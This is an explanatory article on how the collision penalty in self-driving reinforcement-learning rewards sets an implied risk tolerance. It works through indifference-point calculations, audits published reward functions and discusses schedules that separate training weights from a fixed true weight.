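# Setting a risk tolerance in the reward function of a self-driving car, apart from the weights used in training

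## Rewards, policies and the two jobs of a collision penalty

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function that scores events on the road, instead of writing rules for when to brake or pull out. A learning algorithm then searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total score. For a self-driving car, the reward function usually includes a penalty for collisions. The size of that penalty relative to the reward for making a trip determines how much collision risk the car should accept to complete it. The penalty also affects whether the car learns to drive at all, because an untrained car crashes constantly and, if the penalty is large, may score best by staying parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed that engineers stop using one number for both purposes.

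### A drive across an intersection

In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. The car starts from a standstill. Time runs in steps of 0.2 seconds, and at each decision the program receives the state, a description of where the surrounding cars are, which way they point and how fast they move. It then outputs an action. In the simplest version of the experiment, the car can only wait or go, and once it goes, it continues to the far side. A policy is the rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. An engineer can write one by hand ("go when no car will reach the junction within so many seconds"), or a learning algorithm can produce one as a neural network.

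The program also receives a reward, which Isele and colleagues built from three numbers:

- −0.01 for every time step;
- −10 for a collision;
- +1 for reaching the far side of the intersection.

A trial ends when the car succeeds, collides or runs out of time. The time limit is 100 steps, or 20 seconds, when nothing blocks the car's view.

The return is the sum of the rewards collected over one drive. Knox and colleagues worked out three returns for this reward function, on the assumption that a successful crossing takes four seconds. Four seconds are 20 steps, which cost 0.2, so a success returns 0.8. A crash halfway across returns −10.1. A car that never moves pays for all 100 steps and returns −1. (Isele's learning algorithm also shrank later rewards slightly, a common device called discounting. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of these sums because they treat it as an aid to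 learning and no part of the task.)

Traffic varies, so the same policy earns different returns on different drives. The average over all possible drives is the policy's expected return, which the learning algorithm is designed to increase. A policy that crosses in four seconds 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−10.1), or −0.29.

A policy improves over many repeated attempts. Isele and colleagues used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates, for every state and action, the return that will follow. After each step the algorithm adds the reward just received to the network's estimate for the best next action, and shifts the old estimate towards that sum. The policy then picks the action with the highest estimate. The wait-or-go network needed 250,000 simulated crossings, and a network that could also speed up and slow down on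 the way needed a million. Much recent driving research uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy directly by making actions more probable if they went better than expected and less probable if they went worse. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train cars that at first moved at random and kept hitting each other and the road edge. After a billion steps the cars reached 99.8% of their goals in unseen traffic scenes, with a collision rate of 0.44%.

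Isele's trained wait-or-go network collided seven times in 40,000 test crossings of the four easier junctions, and in 0.84% of trials on a busy six-lane road. The team tuned a hand-written rule to the lowest safety margin that gave no collisions. That rule never hit anything, but it got across the six-lane road in only 39.2% of trials, compared with 98.46% for the network.

### One number, two jobs

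Nobody can say which of those two is the better driver without first deciding how much worse a collision is than a trip that never happens. In a reward function, the collision penalty expresses that decision.

In a harder version of the experiment, Isele and colleagues placed obstacles beside the road, extended the time limit to 60 seconds and programmed the other cars not to brake. With the shortest obstacles, a network that could creep forward for a better view crossed in 92.8% of trials and collided in 7.1%. The hand-written rule, also allowed to creep, crossed in 84.1%, never collided and timed out in the rest. Applying the three reward numbers to the reported averages gives the network an expected return between −0.3 and −0.6, and the rule about −0.8. The network scores higher even though it crashes in one trial out of fourteen, so an algorithm that works as intended will move towards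 its policy. Isele and colleagues did not offer their reward as a safety standard, and they wrote that a collision rate of zero is very important, but a penalty of 10 implies a judgement about risk even if nobody intended one.

If the collision penalty is too light, crashing can score better than waiting, because a collision ends the drive and the time penalty with it. At 0.01 per step, 1,000 steps of waiting add up to the same penalty as one crash. That is 200 seconds, so without a time limit, a car stuck behind a stalled lorry for longer than that would get a higher total reward by ramming it early on. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the same fault as a general weakness of rewards that penalise lack of progress.

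Making the penalty much larger, the obvious remedy, can stop the car from learning to cross safely, because the penalty's second job is to guide training. A beginner that crashes in half of its attempts has an expected return from driving of −4.65 even at a penalty of 10, well below the −1 for never moving. At a penalty of 1,000, its expected return is about −500. Even a far better driver that crashes once in 500 crossings would score −1.2 under that penalty, still worse than never moving. The algorithm therefore makes setting off less probable, so the car attempts fewer crossings, has fewer successes to learn from, and stops improving. Knox and colleagues remark that an algorithm in this position has correctly learned that its current policy is not safe enough to drive.

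The averages overstate the trap somewhat, because a beginner has options besides always going and always waiting. It can learn to go when the road is empty and build from there, and Isele's network got past this stage with a penalty of 10. Still, the problem occurs in practice. Cornelisse and colleagues describe how it arises when a car may continue after a collision and receives a penalty each time. A randomly driving car is much more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal, so nearly all its early feedback is negative. The algorithm then lowers the probability of the actions that led there, such as accelerating, and the cars freeze, staying on the road without heading for the goal. They suggest using enough exploration, meaning random variation in the actions, for the car to reach its goal a few times early in training.

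Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) addressed the same concern in *CaRL* by keeping the collision penalty small, so that it would not punish the car for starting to drive early in training. The car earns up to 100 points for completing its route and loses only 1 point for a collision, which also ends the drive. The size of the penalty also mattered in the robot experiments reported in *OptLayer* (2017). A penalty of 20 was too low for the robot to learn to avoid obstacles, while a penalty of 1,000 reduced collisions but discouraged exploration. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar rewards, but the robot had half as many collisions with 200. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) addresses a milder form of the problem by keeping a progress term in its reward, because a planner might otherwise crawl to avoid collisions.

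A car can stay still for reasons other than too heavy a collision penalty. Jaeger and colleagues also trained with an older reward function that rewards correct position and orientation on the road, and with large training batches the car got stuck not driving on many routes. The car collected those rewards while stationary, and the collision penalty had little to do with its failure to drive.

The two jobs can require different penalties. How bad a collision is compared with a missed trip stays the same however well the car drives. But as Knox and colleagues point out, how large the penalty can be before it hinders learning depends on how well the car currently drives, so that limit changes as the policy improves. Abouelazm and colleagues add that a hand-set collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of every other reward in the sum. For example, a penalty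 of 10 matters far more when the reward for reaching the goal is 1 than when it is 1,000.

When a learner struggles, engineers often add a shaping reward, which is a reward that helps learning but is not part of the task's goal. A typical example is a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane, which guides the car early in training but is not the purpose of a trip.

Knox and colleagues judge that Isele's reward contains no shaping. Its penalty per time step can belong to the task, because passengers care about lost time. That penalty might look like shaping because it also discourages idling, and *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) uses a steady penalty for that purpose in a parking simulation.

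### Two senses of risk

Knox and colleagues use "risk tolerance" to describe how a reward function trades off collisions against completed trips. It can be expressed as the number of kilometres per collision at which the reward function gives driving and staying parked the same expected return. With a stricter tolerance, the car must average more kilometres per collision for driving to be worthwhile.

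Economists and statisticians often use "attitude to risk" differently, to mean an attitude to the spread of outcomes around their average. For example, under Isele's reward, a policy that crosses in four seconds and crashes once in twenty trials has an expected return of 0.255. A policy that waits for a wide gap, takes 15 seconds and always crosses safely has a return of 0.25. An algorithm that maximises expected return scores the two almost equally. A person who dislikes spread would clearly prefer the slow policy, because every drive under it earns the same return.

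The near-tie in this example comes from the values in the reward function, and risk tolerance in the sense of Knox and colleagues concerns those values. Under Isele's numbers, eleven seconds of delay lower the expected return about as much as a one-in-twenty chance of a crash. With a collision penalty of 1,000, the fast policy would have an expected return of about −49, and plain averaging would favour the slow one by a wide margin. Penalising spread in the returns as well may be sensible, but that would change how the algorithm adds up returns, not the reward function.

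### Where driving research uses reinforcement learning in 2026

A driving policy that learned by trial and error on public roads would crash as it learned, so the trials take place in simulators. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give this reason for their set-up in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They use self-play, in which many copies of one policy share a simulated road and learn from meeting each other. They train on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of drivable lanes, and one of their models went through the equivalent of 630 years of driving. Their goal is to put the policy into a real car in Tartu, which they have not yet done.

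Large-scale self-play alone has not eliminated driving failures. *CounterPlay* (2026) starts from a policy that still failed to yield, or ran out of time, after 100 billion steps of self-play. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies the gap between self-play driving and human driving as one of the main obstacles to use on real roads. A little human data seems to help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of tests against rule-based traffic, and adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving reduced that to 16.8%.

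Other teams begin with the human data. In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) first taught a large vision-language model to imitate recorded drives, then trained it on corrections of its own failures, and used reinforcement learning only as the last stage. The whole procedure raised the model's score on the NAVSIM planning benchmark from 87.7 to 91.7. *CorrectionPlanner* also applies reinforcement learning to a policy that has already learned from expert drivers. Knox and colleagues mention good starting policies as one way around the standing-still problem. Designers who use one still have to decide how large the collision penalty should be.

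### Four views on where the tolerance belongs

Knox and colleagues want to set the risk tolerance in a true reward function, which defines the task and how to value outcomes, and keep it fixed there. The collision penalty used in training would start small and rise to the true value as the policy improves.

Engineers usually take a simpler approach. They keep a single reward function, train a policy, watch it drive and adjust the weights until they are satisfied. The risk tolerance is then whatever the final weights imply.

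A third group would take the tolerance out of the reward and state it as a constraint, a fixed upper limit on expected collisions that the learning algorithm must stay within while it optimizes for progress. Isele and colleagues already described integrating safety constraints into learning as ongoing research, and *OptLayer* argues for constraints because a robot would have to collide to learn from a penalty, which is unacceptable in the real world.

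On the remaining view, the engineer picks the risk tolerance after training, by setting the inputs of a policy that can already drive. Sisask and colleagues draw the collision penalty at random for each simulated car and give the policy that number as an input, so that one network learns to drive cautiously, recklessly and in between. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also varies the reward weights during training and fixes them when the policy is used. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) credits the technique with producing robust policies and traces it to a self-play system called GIGAFLOW.

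## Calculating the risk tolerance of a reward function

Each of those four views requires the risk tolerance as a number, which anyone with a finished reward function can calculate with a little algebra. The calculation uses the returns of three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that ends in a collision, and one that never starts. Knox and colleagues use it to check existing reward functions. It also works in reverse, giving the collision penalty that expresses a chosen tolerance.

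### The indifference point

The method comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice between gambles. One of its axioms, continuity, concerns a gamble that yields the best of three outcomes with probability p and the worst otherwise. According to the axiom, some value of p makes this gamble exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for certain.

For a car, the worst outcome is a crash, the middle one is staying parked and the best is a completed trip. Knox and colleagues assume that the crash happens halfway along the route. Writing G for the return of a drive, the indifference point is the p that satisfies

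G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

The left side is the certain return of not driving, and the right side is the expected return of driving. Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

The intersection reward of Isele and colleagues gives returns of −1 for staying put, 0.8 for a safe crossing and −10.1 for a crash. If every attempt to cross ends in either a safe crossing or a crash, trying to cross has the same expected return as staying put when the probability of a safe crossing, p, is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. A car therefore has a higher expected return than one that never moves as long as it crashes in fewer than about one in six attempts.

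The same result is easier to see as a balance of gains and losses. A completed crossing returns 1.8 more than staying put, and a crash returns 9.1 less, so about five completed crossings (9.1/1.8 = 5.06) make up for one crash. That ratio equals p/(1 − p), and it leads directly to a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × path length

The 0.5 represents the half trip that the car completes before it crashes. Knox and colleagues take the path to be six lane widths long, or about 0.02 km, which gives 5.56 × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision. Under this reward, driving is barely worthwhile for a car that collides once every 110 metres.

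### A second example, with a misprint

*LeTS-Drive* (2019) steers a simulated car through crowds of pedestrians, using a learned policy to guide a search over future moves. Its reward function subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second and another 0.1 for every action that changes the car's speed. For a collision, it subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. It gives no bonus for arriving. Abouelazm and colleagues consider penalties that rise with impact speed easier to justify than a single hand-picked number.

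Knox and colleagues calculated the three returns by assuming a 40-metre route and using the averages reported for the system's best version, 29.6 seconds and 18.2 speed changes per trip. A completed trip then has a return of −31.42. A car that stands still until the simulation ends after 120 seconds has a return of −120.

The crash return printed in the article, −515.71, does not follow from the stated reward. Half a trip contributes −15.71. The average speed is 40/29.6, or 1.35 metres per second, and its square is 1.83, so the collision contributes −1,000 × (1.83 + 0.5), or about −2,326. The total is about −2,342. The printed figure is the return for a collision at zero speed. It seems to be only a misprint, because the article's p of 0.9617 follows from −2,342, whereas −515.71 would give 0.817. The published tolerance of 1.02 km per collision is therefore right for these assumptions. The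 misprinted return would have led to 0.20 km.

If the penalty depends on the speed of the collision, the risk tolerance does too. In the example, if the car hit a pedestrian at 5 metres per second instead of walking pace and everything else stayed the same, the penalty would be 25,500 and the indifference point would move to about 11.5 km per collision.

### From a chosen tolerance to a penalty

Suppose an engineer wants the intersection reward to express a tolerance of one collision per 100,000 km. Each crossing is 0.02 km long, so that distance is five million crossings. Every completed crossing returns 1.8 more than staying put, so the collision penalty has to be about five million times 1.8, or 9 million, compared with the penalty of 10 that Isele and colleagues used.

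In general, the required penalty is approximately

(target kilometres per collision / path length) × (G(success) − G(idle))

The exact calculation subtracts the half trip before the crash and adjusts for the time penalties, but at realistic targets these corrections are too small to change the rounded result.

Many driving rewards give points for distance covered instead of arrival, which makes the calculation even simpler because the path length cancels out. If the car gets r points per kilometre and nothing while parked, the tolerance is the collision penalty divided by r. At one point per metre, a penalty of 100 gives a tolerance of 0.1 km per collision, and a tolerance of 100,000 km per collision requires a penalty of 100 million.

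The tolerance depends on the size of the penalty relative to the other rewards, so such figures can be far larger than the penalties of 10 or 100 that researchers normally use. An engineer could leave the intersection penalty at 10 and divide every other reward by 900,000, and the tolerance would be the same. Rescaling does not help a policy that is just starting to learn, though. At 100,000 km per collision, driving earns a higher return than standing still only if the policy crashes less than once in five million crossings. The trained wait-or-go network, which crashed seven times in 40,000 crossings, would have an expected return of about −1,570, compared with −1 for a car that never moved.

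### Settings that move the tolerance

The risk tolerance depends on the returns for completing a trip and for not driving, as well as on the collision penalty. Anything that changes either return also changes the tolerance, including settings that engineers choose for unrelated reasons.

The time limit, for example, affects the tolerance. In the trials with obstacles, Isele and colleagues used 60 seconds instead of 20. A car that never moves is then penalized for 300 steps instead of 100 and gets a return of −3. With the same four-second crossing, p falls to 0.65 and the tolerance to about 0.05 km per collision. The longer limit more than halved the safety requirement without any change to the reward function. Beyond about 200 seconds there is no indifference point, because waiting out the limit scores worse than crashing. Knox and colleagues suspect that most time limits exist to make training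 practical and are not part of the task, which would make their influence on the tolerance more awkward.

The tolerance also depends on what "not driving" means. The figure of 0.11 km assumes that the car sits at the junction and is penalized for every second. If it instead stayed in the garage with a return of 0, driving would have to be safer to be worthwhile, and the tolerance would be 0.26 km. Under the *LeTS-Drive* reward, a perfect trip returns −31.42, so a car left in the garage would score higher, and no crash rate would be low enough to justify setting off. Driving is worthwhile under that reward only because a car that stands still loses up to 120 points, and that number depends on a cut-off that the system's designers did not treat as the end of a drive in training.

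Designers sometimes penalize standing still on purpose. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this by including a constant −0.1 per step in the reward. Because the constant makes standing still worse, it also makes a slightly higher crash rate worthwhile. Other terms in this reward matter far more. The basic version adds the car's speed in metres per second at every step, so a car travelling at the desired 8 metres per second earns 200 points, the size of the collision penalty, in only about 25 steps.

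When a reward function rewards arrival, its tolerance in kilometres per collision depends on trip length. The three intersection numbers fix a crash probability per trip, whatever the trip's length. An engineer who reused them for 10 km journeys, and adjusted the time penalties to keep the same three returns, would get a tolerance of about 56 km per collision instead of 0.11. Comparing 0.11 km with figures for ordinary driving is somewhat unfair, because the 20 metres through the intersection are among the most dangerous of any journey. But even if a car met one such intersection in every kilometre and never crashed anywhere else, the tolerance would be only five or six kilometres per collision.

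Discounting makes a reward function more tolerant of crashes that happen later. In the intersection experiments, each step into the future multiplied a reward by 0.99. If the factor applies at every 0.2-second step, a collision one minute ahead is 300 steps away and counts for about 5% of its weight (0.99^300), so the penalty of 10 shrinks to 0.49. Saving two seconds immediately is worth 0.1, which balances a 20% chance of a crash a minute later, compared with 1% without discounting.

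Discounting shrinks the reward for arriving a minute from now by the same proportion as the penalty for crashing a minute from now, so it changes how both compare with what happens now but not how they compare with each other. For the short crossing with the 20-second limit, discounting makes the tolerance a little stricter, at 0.14 km, because most of what the car loses by never moving comes later than the crash would. Other discount settings can have a much larger effect. Knox and colleagues list a factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second for CIRL, a system for city driving. At that rate, a collision five seconds ahead keeps only half a percent of its weight.

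Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, which is reasonable when judging what a reward function specifies. But the learner maximises the discounted sum of rewards, so its risk tolerance can differ from the one its designers specified.

### What published reward functions tolerate

Knox and colleagues applied the test to other researchers' published work. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. These were all the papers they found in leading robotics and machine-learning venues when their survey began, plus some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They chose ten for close study, arbitrarily by their own account. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive, so the team got the missing details by writing to the researchers.

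The team excluded one of the ten because collisions appeared to be impossible in its task. For the other nine, they first checked whether a drive that crashes halfway scores worse than not driving, which is simpler than finding the indifference point. The returns below are the team's, rounded, except for the crash return for driving among pedestrians, which is the corrected one.

| Task | Crash halfway | Not driving | Completed trip |
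|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving, CARLA simulator's own baseline | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a planner below the policy | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| City driving with a preset target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
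| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

In seven of the nine reward functions, the crash scored higher than staying parked. These functions give the car points continuously while it drives, so a car that crashes halfway keeps roughly half of what a full trip would earn, and the crash penalty is too small to offset that. Under CIRL's reward, for example, a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second. It loses 100 points for hitting another vehicle, plus 100 for each tenth of a second it spends in the oncoming lane. The formula has no sensible solution for these seven, because even a policy that crashed on every trip would outscore a parked car.

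The two rewards with the right order, calculated above, have risk tolerances of 0.11 and 1.02 km per collision. Neither requires driving as safe as that of legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, whose crash rate the team roughly estimated from police-reported crashes. Even the stricter one, the *LeTS-Drive* reward, would favour driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers.

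The team's assumptions could in principle have produced some of the reversals, because most of them favour a moving car, including one that crashes. The team assumed that the car collected as much of any positive reward as possible and incurred no avoidable penalties before the crash. They used a route of 1 km when they could not find or estimate the real length. They also included shaping rewards in the score, since the papers did not separate these from the other rewards.

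The assumed speed and route length do not seem to determine the result. A reward equal to the car's speed at every step adds up to a reward for distance, so the assumed speed hardly affects the total. On any route longer than about 60 metres, the crash still scores higher than not driving under CIRL's reward. Knox and colleagues invited readers to try other assumptions and expected the overall result to hold.

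One of the seven, the racing paper, presented its task as a video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Without it, six of the remaining eight fail. Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside the close study, but from reading those reward functions they expected a similar proportion to fail.

The sample shows that competent researchers routinely published reward functions whose implied risk tolerance nobody could have wanted, and that three short calculations would have revealed the problem. But the sample is small and comes entirely from research in which crashes hurt nobody, so it does not show that any company would put such a reward function into a car on the road.

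### The risk that a policy actually takes

An indifference point of 0.11 km per collision is the worst crash rate at which driving still scores as well as not driving. A good learning algorithm searches for the best policy available, which may crash far less often than once every 110 metres.

How much risk the best policy takes depends on what it can gain by taking more. In the intersection reward, saving a second adds 0.05, and a crash instead of a safe crossing subtracts about 10.9, so saving one second justifies just under half a percentage point of extra crash risk. The best policy keeps waiting as long as another second of waiting reduces the risk by more than that. In light traffic, a wide gap soon appears and the car can cross with almost no risk. In heavy traffic, the same reward leads to more dangerous crossings, even though its indifference point is the same.

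Two reward functions can have the same indifference point and still lead to different driving. Suppose a second reward function gave 1 for a crossing, subtracted 5.06 for a crash and had no time penalty. Its indifference point would also be 0.11 km per collision. But waiting would not lower the reward until the time limit, so the best policy would wait for the safest gap it could expect to get and would not take even a small risk to save a few seconds.

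Isele and colleagues' measurements confirm how wide the gap can be. On the left turn across two lanes, the manoeuvre that gave the 0.02 km path length, the wait-or-go network crashed once in 10,000 trials. That is one collision in about 200 km, some 1,800 times the distance at the indifference point. One crash is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but no plausible error would explain a gap that large.

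A trained policy can also exceed the break-even crash rate. With 60-metre obstacles and the 60-second limit, the network that could only wait or go crashed in 36.65% of trials, slightly above the 35% at which driving and not driving score the same. Its successful crossings took 21.3 seconds on average, much longer than the four seconds in the formula, which lowered its score further. Based on the reported averages, its expected return before discounting was at most −3.9, while a car that never moved would have scored −3. An optimal policy would have scored at least −3, because it could have stayed put, but training does not always find an optimal policy.

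With 90-metre obstacles, the same network crashed less often, in 27.9% of trials, but its score was even lower, at −4.3 or below. Nearly half of its trials ran out of time, and the successful ones took half a minute. The indifference formula assumes that a car that sets off either arrives promptly or crashes. If a policy often runs out of time or arrives late, its crash rate alone is not enough to judge whether driving was worthwhile.

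### The same calculation for a reward from 2026

The audited papers date from 2017 to 2020, and reward design has changed since then. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduced a driving benchmark in May 2026 and lists every coefficient of two fixed reward functions, one simple and one complex, so the test can use those numbers unchanged.

Both versions give 1 point when the car reaches its goal. A collision subtracts 0.1 for every metre per second of speed, plus a fixed 0.5 in the simple version or 3 in the complex one. The simple version's only other term is a penalty for leaving the road. The complex version adds small terms for lane position, speed and time, and a penalty for harsh acceleration, braking or steering. Its time penalty applies only while the car is moving or accelerating, so a parked car receives no penalty in either version. Unlike at the intersection, a longer episode therefore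 does not increase the penalty for idling.

The benchmark's episodes last 9.1 seconds, but the distance to the goal varies. If the car drives at 10 metres per second for the whole episode, it travels 91 metres and the speed part of the collision penalty is 1. Not driving returns 0 and a completed trip returns 1, or very nearly 1 in the complex version if the drive is smooth.

- Simple version: a crash returns −1.5, p is 0.6, and the tolerance is 0.18 km per collision.
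- Complex version: a crash returns about −4, p is 0.8, and the tolerance is about 0.41 km per collision.

Both rewards pass the test that seven of the older ones failed, since a crash scores below not driving, but the tolerance is no stricter than before. The simple version makes driving worthwhile for a car that crashes in up to 40% of its attempts, and the complex version for one that crashes in up to 20%. Neither tolerance is strict at other speeds. The two are 0.07 and 0.18 km at 5 metres per second, and 0.55 and 1.0 km at 20 metres per second. If the simple version's code leaves out the speed part of the penalty, its tolerance at 10 metres per second is only 0.09 km.

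The comfort penalty also affects the risk tolerance, although it is unrelated to collisions. Every tenth of a second, it subtracts 0.05 for each limit the car exceeds, so 20 breaches cancel the whole reward for arriving. A car with ten breaches per trip gains only about 0.5 by completing the trip. The complex version's risk tolerance then changes from about 0.4 to about 0.8 km per collision, even though the collision penalty is the same.

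Knox and colleagues intended their checks for performance measures as well as rewards, so they also apply to the benchmark's own score. The score multiplies its components, so a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. A crash therefore counts the same as a refusal to drive, and any policy that completes an occasional drive scores higher than a parked car, however often it crashes. The benchmark also reports collision rates separately, so readers can still see the difference.

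The policy trained on the simple reward was much safer than its indifference point. In 1,000 scenarios chosen for difficult interactions, it caused a collision in 0.5% of drives when the surrounding cars ran on a self-play policy of the same kind, 4.0% when they followed a rule-based model, and 21.2% when they replayed recorded human drives and could not react to it. The reward also penalises collisions that other drivers cause, so these rates understate how often the policy incurred the collision penalty. The rate of collisions it caused varied about fortyfold across these tests, although its reward function, and therefore its risk tolerance, stayed the same.

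## The view that the tolerance is fixed and only the training weight changes

Knox and colleagues hold that the risk tolerance should stay fixed even though a policy's collision rate changes throughout training and when the traffic changes. They consider the true reward function part of the task description, and say it "should not change as a function of the policy". If a learner needs a lighter penalty, the designer can supply one as a temporary aid.

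The view's proponents arrived at it while answering the objection that a strict penalty teaches the car to stay parked. They recommend a good starting policy and open, rigorous reward shaping, and they sketch one way to do the shaping. The designer writes a true reward function with a risk tolerance that would be acceptable on real roads. The training weight starts small, rises as the policy improves, and ends at the true weight. From then on the learner receives only the true reward, so they consider the method policy-invariant once the shaping ends.

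The proposal takes up only a few sentences of a long article, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2023. The proposal includes no starting value, no rule for raising the weight and no experiment. The intersection task is simple enough that some of the missing detail can be worked out.

### How large a penalty a beginner can bear

In that task, a completed crossing returns 0.8 and a car that never moves gets −1. A crash halfway costs 0.1 in time penalties plus the collision penalty, written here as w. If a policy crashes on a share q of its trips and completes all the others, its expected return is

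(1 − q) × 0.8 − q × (0.1 + w)

Driving scores higher than standing still when this is greater than −1, which means

w < 1.8/q − 0.9

If a policy crashes once in ten trips, its nine completed crossings each gain 1.8 over never moving, or 16.2 in total. Before the collision penalty, the crashed trip gains another 0.9, because it ends early and avoids most of the time penalty. Over the ten trips, the policy therefore scores higher than never moving as long as the collision penalty is below 17.1.

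For a beginner that crashes on half its trips, driving scores higher than never moving only if the crash penalty is below 2.7. At one crash in a hundred trips, that limit rises to 179. The trained wait-or-go network of Isele and colleagues crashed seven times in 40,000 crossings, which puts its limit at about 10,000, a thousand times the penalty used in its training. The penalty also has a lower limit of 0.9, below which a certain crash halfway across scores higher than never moving. The beginner's usable range is therefore 0.9 to 2.7.

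These limits are less strict than the formula suggests, since a policy can also learn to cross only when the road is clear. But they explain why no constant penalty suits all of training. A penalty of 17 is about the limit for a policy with a 10% crash rate. Once the crash rate is down to 1%, the same penalty gives little incentive to reduce it further. Another tenfold reduction, to 0.1%, would add only 0.16 to the expected return, which the car could also gain by crossing a little over three seconds faster. A designer who wants the policy to keep getting safer has to raise the weight.

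### A schedule that ends at the true weight

The true weight in this task is about 9 million for a tolerance of one collision per 100,000 km. Suppose the designer always keeps the training weight at half the break-even penalty. Other rules are possible, but this one makes the arithmetic easy.

| Crash rate | Break-even penalty | Training weight | Expected return in training | Expected return at the true weight |
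|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.7 | 1.35 | −0.33 | −4.5 million |
| 1 in 10 | 17.1 | 8.6 | −0.15 | −900,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 179 | 90 | −0.10 | −90,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18,000 | 9,000 | −0.10 | −899 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.8 million | 900,000 | −0.10 | −8.2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 18 million | 9 million | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The learner's return hardly changes from the top of the table to the bottom, although the crash rate falls by a factor of five million, because the designer keeps raising the penalty enough to offset the fall. Only the last column shows the improvement.

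A parked car scores −1 at any weight. In the last column, every policy except the one in the bottom row scores less than −1, so a designer who follows Knox and colleagues would keep training these policies in simulation but not put any of them on the road. The light training weight allows the car to practice but has no bearing on whether it is fit to drive.

The designer also has to choose what triggers an increase in the weight. If the weight follows the policy's measured crash rate, it may never reach its final value of 9 million. A policy that stops improving at one crash in a million crossings would leave the weight at 900,000, which corresponds to only 10,000 km per collision. If the weight instead rises on a fixed timetable, it will reach 9 million, but it may rise faster than the policy improves, so that parking scores higher than driving. Parking would be the right choice under the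 true reward function for a policy that still crashes too often.

Knox and colleagues define the learner's reward as the true reward plus a shaping reward. By that definition, a schedule with a true collision weight of 9 million and a training weight of 9,000 gives the learner a shaping bonus of 8,991,000 points for every collision. Such a bonus could never be part of the task, and it is tolerable in training only because simulated crashes hurt nobody and the designer intends to reduce it to zero.

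### What a reward is for

The idea that a designer and a learner may need different rewards is older than this proposal. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether an artificial agent should have the same goals as its designer. They used one reward function to measure success for the designer and gave the agent another to act on. They then searched for the agent's reward function that led to the most success by the designer's measure.

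In one experiment, a simulated bird hunts for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten, and the bird cannot see a worm until it stands on it. A bird that acted on the designer's reward ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.006 eaten by a bird that moved at random. The researchers then added a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current position, although nobody valued varied movement for its own sake. That bird searched the corridors systematically and ate 0.0745 worms per step, about two-thirds as many as a much more capable planner that kept track of where the worm might be.

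In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate planning depths but made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which is far enough to find food from anywhere in the grid. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, a separate reward helps less as the agent becomes less limited. A rising collision weight fits this pattern, since the training weight approaches the true weight as the policy improves.

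*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, also treats the designer's reward as a fixed part of the problem, and presents an algorithm that adjusts the agent's reward during its lifetime to increase the designer's. Knox and colleagues assume that a car needs a lighter penalty only while it is a beginner. But Sorg, Singh and Lewis stress that an agent with built-in limits often does best with a reward that leads to permanently different behaviour. If a driving network has lasting limits, such as poor sight or too little computing power, then training it on the true weight at the end might not produce the best car by the designer's own measure. Both groups agree that the true reward function would still be the right one to judge the car by.

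In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe the same two roles for a reward: it can define the task, and it can provide "bread crumbs" that make the task easier to learn. They study only how well a reward can define a task, and they first describe tasks without reference to a reward. They argue that naming the best behaviour is not enough. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, for example, an instruction to reach the goal quickly does not specify whether walking into the fire is worse than staying at the start. They therefore also describe tasks as rankings of behaviours or of outcomes.

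Setting a risk tolerance requires a ranking that includes cars that sometimes crash. A car that always crossed in four seconds and never crashed would get the highest possible score whether the crash penalty was 10 or 9 million. The two penalties differ in how they rank cars that sometimes crash, both against each other and against a parked car. Policy invariance, by definition, guarantees only that the best policies stay the best. Because a real car will never be perfect, its designer also needs to know how a shaping reward affects the ranking of the other policies.

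### Outcomes and ways of behaving

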